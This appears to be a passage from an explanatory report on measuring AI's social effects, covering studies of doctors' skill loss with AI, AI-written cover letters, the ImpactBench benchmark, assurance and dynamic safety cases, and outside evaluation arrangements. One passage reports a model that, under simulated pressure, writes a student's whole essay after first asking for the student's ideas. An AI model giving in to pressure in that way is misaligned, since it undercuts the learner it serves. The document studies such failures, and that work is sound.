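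Both Norwegian changes between the first and last phases could be due to chance. A loss is still possible, because the interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors would probably have improved over those years anyway, which could hide some harm from the software. As in Poland, there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without it.

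Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, so they may have come to expect the AI's markings, while the Norwegian doctors had time to readjust after the AI was gone. Okumura and colleagues' study fits this explanation less well, since its doctors kept using AI and did not get worse without it. But that study's team included developers of the software, and its results come from one centre.

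*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Only one of the review's nine main studies, the Polish one, measured doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI. Adding the Norwegian trial strengthens the case against a large, permanent loss of skill among trained doctors. A temporary drop while the software is in use remains plausible, and would matter whenever the software failed.

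### How an AI writing tool changed hiring

An AI system can also change an institution by doing what its developers intended. On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects, added a button that wrote a cover letter for the job an applicant was viewing. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications to over 100,000 jobs from before and after the launch. They measured how well each letter was tailored to the job by comparing its keywords with those in the advertisement.

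Only workers on certain paid membership plans got the tool, so Cui and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the change in these workers' letters with the change in everybody else's. Access made letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (the employer contacting the worker) by 5.2%. The effect on tailoring held up in checks that allowed the two groups' trends to differ somewhat, but the effect on callbacks didn't. Because the groups were competing for the same jobs, some of the extra callbacks may also have been ones that workers without the tool would otherwise have received, and difference-in-differences counts that loss as part of the benefit.

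OpenAI had released GPT-4, which can also write cover letters, five weeks before the launch. Cui and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's effect had levelled off by then and offered evidence for this. The assumption would fail if paying members kept adopting GPT-4 faster than other workers did.

Employers then changed how they chose workers. Before the launch, a well-tailored letter was a sign that the applicant had read the advertisement and made an effort. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, with a larger fall among employers who had recently hired on the site. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which reflect their past work on the site, rose by 22%.

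Employers could no longer learn much about applicants from a good letter. A test of the writing tool would have missed this problem because its letters were fine. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no track record to show. They found no change in overall hiring or wages, though their data end five months after the launch.

The evidence about how employers responded is weaker than the evidence about the letters. Employers saw applications from both groups of workers, so there was no separate market without the tool for comparison, which makes it harder to rule out GPT-4 as part of the cause. The timing and the stronger reaction of experienced employers support the idea that employers noticed AI-written letters, but they don't show how much of the change the tool caused.

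### Scoring behaviour before the effects appear

Developers want to know about such effects before they release a model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model behaves in ways that experts think will help or harm the people who use it. The researchers, led from the MIT Media Lab, drew on theories of well-being and existing benchmarks to choose three broad domains (psychological, physical and social). They then held a workshop, invited experts and organisations to submit behaviours worth testing, and adapted measures from earlier work. Claude Opus 5 drafted the criteria and the team's experts revised them, leaving 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks.

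Each criterion has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 simulates the user for up to six turns and puts pressure on the model at planned points. GPT-5.6 Luna then labels whether the behaviour occurred in the conversation. A model passes if it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids a harmful one.

Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

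The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases where several experts had rated the same conversation. Those cases covered only four of the 809 criteria. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second to another GPT-5.6 model on both overall scores. A judge from a different developer would help check that ranking.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that ImpactBench measures proxies, not outcomes. A high score for supporting independence doesn't show that users become more independent. The scenarios are also stress tests, so the failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Researchers could test whether the scores predict outcomes by randomly assigning students to a high-scoring or a low-scoring model for a year and then testing them without AI. Developers can already use ImpactBench to find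 behaviour worth changing, but until such a trial is done, schools shouldn't treat a good score as evidence that their pupils will learn more.

### What developers and outside evaluators publish

A school or hospital that looks for published evidence of AI's social impacts will find it uneven. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues in the EvalEval coalition, covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outside evaluators. It reviews their coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

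Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers have reliable information about where the training data came from, what resources the computing infrastructure uses or how the moderators work. Developers said in interviews that they give such disclosures low priority unless these help sell the product or satisfy a rule. More outside research would therefore reveal little about these subjects unless developers have a reason to release the information.

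Even this review leaves out most of the effects that the colonoscopy and hiring studies tried to measure. Reuel and colleagues examined only what evaluators can assess about a model without knowing how people will use it, so they excluded effects on trust, inequality and employment, which depend on the setting. That limit was reasonable for a review of general-purpose models, but a developer could report on all seven subjects without having studied whether anyone's skills or job prospects had changed.

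### The objection that nobody can attribute a social effect to one system

How well researchers can isolate one system's effect depends on whether some comparable people went without it. Doctors, for example, use several AI tools, and their workloads, patients and training change as well. Freelancer.com's membership plans happened to create two groups to compare, so Cui and colleagues could estimate how the button changed workers' letters. If public trust in written evidence falls across a whole country, almost everyone has been exposed to many systems at once, and a developer would be mostly right to object that no single system caused the fall. Researchers might compare countries that adopted AI at different speeds, but that would measure the effect of AI in general.

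However, a clinic doesn't always need to know the cause of a decline before it acts. If its doctors find far fewer adenomas without AI than they used to, patients are at risk when the software fails, whether the decline comes from relying on the software or from a tiring schedule. The clinic does need to know the cause to choose a lasting remedy, since more practice without AI won't help doctors who miss adenomas because they are tired.

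### Social effects as conditions of use

Once somebody with the authority to do so has set a limit on a social effect, checking whether a system stays within it is ordinary verification. No test can decide how much unaided skill doctors ought to keep, and some would therefore leave such effects to policy and out of verification. But an airline's 30-day refund deadline is also a policy decision, and a tester can still check whether the airline's assistant follows it.

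Van de Sande and colleagues provide the basis for such a condition. They argue that doctors who hand part of a task to AI may put the freed attention to good use, and that this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. A clinic could turn this into a rule:

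- Doctors perform one in five colonoscopies without AI.
- The clinic compares their yearly detection rate in those examinations with the rate before the software arrived.
- If the rate has fallen by more than four percentage points, the clinic limits use of the software and retrains the doctors until the rate recovers.

A clinic that does 4,000 colonoscopies a year would do 800 of them without AI. If it also has records of 800 from before the rollout and its patients stay similar, a real fall from 28% to 22% would trigger the rule about 82% of the time. With no real fall, chance would trigger it about 4% of the time. The rule wouldn't work for individual doctors, because one who performs ten unaided examinations a week would need about 18 months to reach 800. Examining patients without AI also raises an ethical problem if they get worse care. The clinic could replace some of those examinations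 with recorded videos in which experts have already marked the growths, though videos don't test how well a doctor handles the camera.

The approach needs a baseline, and doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from their first day have no earlier performance to serve as one. The clinic would need to compare them with trainees who learn without AI, who will become harder to find as more hospitals adopt the software.

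It also needs an organisation that can act on the result. Freelancer.com could track the share of callbacks that go to newcomers and change how it ranks applications if the share falls too far. It couldn't stop workers from writing letters with a chatbot elsewhere, and it might reasonably argue that employers are right to prefer people with a good record. For effects such as political polarisation, no single operator is responsible and there is no agreement on what the limit should be. Researchers can still measure those effects and report them to legislators, who can make rules for many systems at once.

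## Building one safety argument from technical and social evidence

A clinic that sets a limit on how much skill its doctors may lose also has other evidence to weigh, such as the software's accuracy and the faults staff have reported. These results come in different units, and no single one is enough to decide whether to keep using the software. Safety engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case for a claim about safety is called a safety case.

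Safety cases are much older than modern AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. It also cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

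### A case for a benefits tool

Suppose a housing benefit office buys an AI tool that reads each application and puts it in one of two queues. Staff pay the claims in the "likely eligible" queue after checking the applicant's identity. A caseworker reads every file in the "likely ineligible" queue and decides whether to refuse the claim.

The office's case starts with the top claim that the tool's sorting mistakes will lead the office to refuse fewer than 0.5% of eligible applicants each month. The claim is this specific because "the tool is safe" is too vague to test. The context limits the claim to one benefit, this year's rules, a named version of the model, and about 14,000 applications a month, of which 10,000 come from eligible people. Payments to ineligible people would need a separate case.

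The office then splits the top claim into sub-claims that are narrow enough to support with evidence. For each one, it looks for defeaters, which are reasons the sub-claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. A hazard analysis is a good source of defeaters.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The software cannot send a refusal unless a caseworker has recorded one | Formal proof about the code that sends letters | Staff can also send letters from another program |
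| The tool puts at most 2% of eligible applications in the wrong queue | System tests on past applications that experts have decided again | This year's applicants differ from last year's |
| Caseworkers correct at least 90% of those mistakes | User study with eligible files planted in the queue | Caseworkers read more carefully in the study than at work |
| The office finds out within a month if wrongful refusals go far above the limit | Monitoring, in which senior staff decide a random 400 refusals again | Senior staff see the first decision and defer to it |

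The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the top claim. An eligible person loses the benefit only if the tool picks the wrong queue and the caseworker then misses the mistake. Each month the tool misplaces 2% of 10,000 eligible applications, or 200, and caseworkers miss 10% of these mistakes, so the office wrongly refuses 20 people a month, or 0.2%. The proof rules out refusals that skip the caseworker, and the monthly check protects against a badly wrong estimate.

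A safety case can easily omit the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning an argument, and defines it as a rule that connects what we know to the claim we are investigating. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for omitting it and going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Readers of such a case can check the test results but not whether they are enough to support the claim.

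Even if every sub-claim holds, 20 people a month lose money they are owed. Safety engineers call this residual risk, and someone with authority has to accept it or pay to reduce it. Under British safety regulation, risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The office could have a second caseworker read all 4,000 files in the "likely ineligible" queue, which would cost £20,000 a month at 12 minutes a file and £25 an hour. If the second reader also caught 90% of the remaining mistakes, 18 more people a month would get the money they are owed, at a cost of about £1,100 each. That doesn't look disproportionate when a family could lose its home.

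### One wrong assumption about staff

The user study measured caseworkers who opened and read each file. The office assumes its caseworkers do the same at work, but its managers expect each of them to clear 60 files a day, and the software lets staff tick a whole page of files and confirm every refusal at once.

Suppose caseworkers confirm 70% of the queue without reading it. They still catch 90% of mistakes in the files they do read, so they correct 54 of the 200 misplaced applications (200 × 0.3 × 0.9). The office wrongly refuses the other 146 people, or 1.46% of eligible applicants, nearly three times the limit.

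The top claim is now false, although most of the evidence for it is still sound. The tool still misplaces only 2% of eligible applications. The study was accurate about people who read the files. The proof is also correct, because every refusal has a caseworker's decision on record, even if the caseworker refused fifty families with one click.

Writing out the safety argument lets the office calculate how much it depends on caseworkers reading the files. If they read a share r of the queue, the number of wrongful refusals is 200 × (1 − 0.9r), which stays at or below 50 only if r is at least about 83%. The office can therefore replace the assumption with this threshold and check whether caseworkers meet it. It could also remove the button that confirms a whole page, which would probably help more than improving the model.

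### What formal proof adds

The proof in this case covers only the program that sends letters, but it covers every combination of clicks, crashes and lost connections that its assumptions allow. Testers might try a million combinations and still miss the one that sends a refusal automatically.

Those assumptions can be narrow. Suppose the supplier also proves that the program can't crash with a memory error while processing one application of up to 50 pages. The proof doesn't cover longer applications or several at once, and it doesn't show that the program sends the right letter. These limits are reasonable for a proof about memory errors, but an assurance case has to state them because "formally verified" sounds as though it covers everything.

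It wouldn't matter much if an AI tool wrote the proof, since a separate program can check each step. People would still have to decide whether the statement being proved is the one they need. Other kinds of evidence have no such checker. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence in an assurance case. If the office asks a model to summarise its interviews with caseworkers, somebody should compare the summary with the transcripts.

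A proof also describes a mathematical model of a system, which may differ from the real one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one limit and stops when it passes a higher one. The paper's software checks every sequence of events that the model of the robot allows, then automatically writes some of the results into the assurance case. But if a real sensor reads too low, the robot will keep patrolling through dangerous radiation, even though the proof is correct.

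The neural network is even harder to verify. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose networks, given long-standing doubts about how practical they are for much simpler software. For the benefits tool, nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of "eligible", because some rules depend on a caseworker's judgement, such as whether two people live as a couple. The office could extend its proof to show that the software rejects any decision on a file the caseworker hasn't opened. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't show that the caseworker had read the file.

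### Cases that reopen

An assurance case can go out of date as soon as the office signs it. For example, if the vendor changes the model without notice, the office's test results will apply to a version it no longer uses.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 to keep the safety argument current throughout a system's life. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. It proposes a management system that links the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that developers can see which parts of the argument a change affects and revise them.

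The links are called safety performance indicators, a term from a US standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold. When the indicator crosses it, the claim no longer counts as established. The benefits office could use two of these indicators.

| Indicator | Claim it belongs to | The claim reopens if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "likely ineligible" files that stay open for at least three minutes | Caseworkers correct 90% of the tool's mistakes | The share falls below 90% in any week |
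| Wrongful refusals among the 400 that senior staff decide again | Fewer than 0.5% of eligible applicants lose the benefit | Senior staff find five or more in a month |

The time that files stay open is a leading indicator, because it can give a warning before many people have lost money. Wrongful refusals are a lagging indicator, because they measure the harm itself, but only after it happens. The office correctly refuses about 3,800 people a month, so if it wrongly refuses another 20, the sample of 400 should contain about two of them. The claim would then reopen by chance about one month in 16. If caseworkers stopped reading most files and wrongful refusals rose to 146, the sample would contain about 15, and the claim would almost certainly reopen in the first month. But if wrongful refusals rose only to the limit of 50, the claim would reopen in about 59% of months, so the office needs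 the leading indicator as well.

A simple running average would react too slowly to bad news. Suppose a claim rests on 2,000 test results, 1,900 of them good, and the latest ten observations include three failures. The average falls from 95.0% to 94.9%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deal with this by treating good and bad news differently. They describe confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1:

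belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

where r is the number of good observations and s the number of failures. With seven good observations and three failures, disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. Good observations gradually raise belief in the claim. Failures also trigger an immediate penalty, which moves some of the existing belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of failure. If the penalty took a quarter of the belief in this example, belief would fall from about 95% to 71%.

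Herd and colleagues tried the method on software that detects traffic cones in a simulated road. The simulator records where every cone is, so the monitor can detect a miss immediately. The benefits office has no such record of correct answers, so it has to pay senior staff to decide cases again. Herd and colleagues deliberately depart from standard probability theory, so the resulting 71% is better used as a warning than as the probability that the claim is true. They recommend keeping leading and lagging indicators in separate sub-claims, because counting the same problem twice would exaggerate it.

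Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a framework that marks a claim in the safety argument as "Reopened" when a monitor finds that one of the claim's assumptions has failed, or when confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95. Each claim includes an estimate of what it would cost to produce its evidence again, which helps engineers decide where to start. So far they have built only the part of the framework that works before release.

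*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, found similar work in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation. These methods help people notice changes sooner, but the people who build a safety case still choose the indicators. They won't measure how long files stay open, for example, unless someone suspects that caseworkers are confirming refusals without reading the files. The office also has to decide in advance what it will do when a claim in the safety case is reopened. It could hide the tool's labels from caseworkers and put every application in one queue until the review is over.

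### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the user study found that caseworkers catch 90% of the tool's mistakes, but the monthly check finds 15 wrongful refusals instead of the expected two. Someone will be tempted to trust the more convenient result or settle on an estimate between the two.

The office should first check whether the two results describe the same thing. The vendor may have updated the model since the study, or senior staff may be applying a stricter definition of eligibility. If the versions and definitions match, the monthly check deserves more weight for the claim about the office, because it covers real decisions made under normal pressure. The study is still useful for finding the cause. If caseworkers catch 90% of mistakes in a quiet room and far fewer at their desks, their working conditions are a more likely cause than their training. The office should treat the claim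 as reopened while it investigates.

Both results can also be right about different people. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 eligible applicants are self-employed, and the tool misplaces 11% of their applications but only 1% of everyone else's. That makes 110 + 90 = 200 mistakes, which matches the 2% error rate that the system tests found. If caseworkers catch 90% of the mistakes in both groups, the office wrongly refuses 1.1% of eligible self-employed people and 0.1% of the others. The top claim is then true on average but false for the self-employed. The office could send self-employed people's applications straight to a caseworker and narrow the context of the claim to everyone else.

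The office could also add a claim about fairness. *Fair by design* (2024) builds an assurance case whose top claim is that an AI system for clinical decision support is fair, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) provides a template for ethical claims more generally. To make a fairness claim, the office has to decide how large a difference between groups it will accept, a decision it could avoid if it reported only an overall error rate.

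Averaging is more misleading when the measures are of different kinds. Suppose the office gives itself 100 for the proof, 98 for the system tests, 90 for the user study and 30 for the share of files that caseworkers read. The average of 79.5 looks decent, even though the arrangement wrongly refuses 146 people a month. Raising the test score from 98 to 99 would halve wrongful refusals but add only 0.25 to the average. If caseworkers read 34% of files instead of 30%, the average would rise by 1 point, but wrongful refusals would fall by only 5%. NIST's ARIA index has a milder form of this problem because it averages across different questions.

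The office should instead set a minimum for each sub-claim and use the argument to work out how failures combine, as in the multiplication above. Some evidence won't fit into a formula. If three caseworkers report that a manager told them never to overrule the tool, the office should treat the reports as a defeater and investigate, even though three is a small sample.

### Confirmation bias, false precision and paperwork

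The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people responsible for it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Having a document that had passed through several organisations probably made everyone more comfortable than they should have been.

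Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI risk the same failure, because developers tend to write them after building a model, to justify releasing it. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They think a safety case should start with development and continue until the system is retired.

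Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for advanced AI because of their "epistemic effects", or how they influence people's thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does gather evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection only if organisations write good safety cases. A company under pressure to release a model has a strong incentive to write a persuasive one, so the office should pay someone who doesn't report to the project's manager to look for defeaters, and should publish any it couldn't resolve.

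Confidence figures can make a weak case look rigorous. Suppose the office is 95% confident in each of its four sub-claims and needs all of them to hold. Its confidence in the top claim should be about 81% if its doubts are independent, but could be anywhere from 80% to 95% depending on how they overlap. The 95% figures are also judgements, and they leave out defeaters that nobody has thought of. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends showing which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on instead of presenting safety as a single yes-or-no property. An official who has to sign the case will learn more from being told that it fails if caseworkers read less than 83% of the files than from an overall confidence of 81%.

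The wide use of safety cases also doesn't prove that they prevent accidents. Industries that require them have inspectors, training and strict engineering standards too, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate. The benefits example supports a more modest claim for them, because writing out the argument revealed an assumption that none of the four pieces of evidence had tested.

### Lessons from medicine, aviation and cars

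Other industries don't let each company decide for itself what counts as good evidence. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from these industries: tests should reflect real risks, metrics should improve with experience, and the institutions that do this work need funding.

Real risks can be tracked before accidents happen. Engineers test aircraft in simulation before anyone flies them, and drug companies must complete staged tests before they give a drug to vulnerable patients. Reports from actual use then reveal problems that those tests missed. The US database of adverse reactions to vaccines helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

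Reports can also improve the next round of tests. A US database of faults in medical devices revealed failures that depended on patients' race, and health officials responded with guidance on including a wider range of people in earlier-stage trials. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI. If monitoring reveals that people often misunderstand and misapply working AI-generated code, developers should start testing whether the code is easy to read.

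Measures of car safety changed in a similar way. The industry first blamed drivers and promoted education and licences. Later it accepted responsibility for how well a car protects people in a crash, and European rules extended that responsibility to protecting pedestrians and cyclists. The benefits office could likewise treat unread files as a fault in its software and targets before blaming careless caseworkers.

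Weidinger and colleagues recognise that the comparison with medicine has limits. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but developers design general-purpose AI for open-ended use, and its behaviour can change over long use by the same person. Testing it is also expensive. In 2022, running one set of benchmarks once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the others. Studies of people cost more. Without public money or a legal requirement, companies will mostly pay for the tests that suit them.

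### Who checks the argument in late 2026

An independent reviewer can look for defeaters that the office missed or did not want to find. Lee and colleagues describe a system in which developers and owners build safety cases, a government body or accredited third party validates them, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that overseers can trace later changes. The United States has begun to arrange outside checks of advanced AI, but these focus on the companies that develop models.

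The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but has not published it. The framework covers only what models can do. Its pre-release tests measure whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders don't know the criteria or the evaluators, so they can't judge the quality of either.

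The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a further problem with the executive order behind the framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers who take part for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to selected partners. The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and publishing the criteria for choosing partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

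In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes a separate White House safety accord as a voluntary agreement on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

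Hiring an auditor and granting access may still produce little useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results of outside evaluation useful now that leading AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. An auditor allowed to read every file at the benefits office would still have to decide a random sample of cases again to learn the rate of wrongful refusals, and would need a stated limit to compare that rate with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. An assurance case would help by giving the auditor specific claims to check, though it couldn't supply reliable measurements where researchers don't yet have them.

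Evaluators' independence is also in dispute. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would keep editorial control and accept no payment that depended on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in the forum's standard for independence. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and nothing in the standard can stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. This last problem is hard to solve under any voluntary scheme in which the company chooses its evaluators.

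OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access the company's chief executive promised in September.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Does it cover deployed use? |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary testing framework | Models' hacking abilities before release | No |
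| White House accord | Developers' safety teams, controls, audits and board reviews | Not necessarily, since it sets no test of how customers use a model |
| AI Evaluator Forum's proposal | Models, company practices and serious incidents of real-world harm | Partly, through incidents and developers' deployment practices |

None of these would examine whether caseworkers in a benefits office read their files. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessments could neglect the harms that most affect people. Testing models for dangerous hacking abilities is still worthwhile, because those abilities could harm people who never chose to use the model. But the office could not use a clean result to judge its own refusals.

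In the EU, a tool that helps decide who gets public benefits would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, so monitoring its use would become compulsory when those rules start to apply in December 2027. Elsewhere, the office may have to find its own reviewer. A charity that advises benefit claimants would be a good candidate, because its advisers already know which applicants tend to be refused wrongly and have no reason to want the tool to pass. The office would have to protect applicants' privacy and pay for the work whatever the charity finds.
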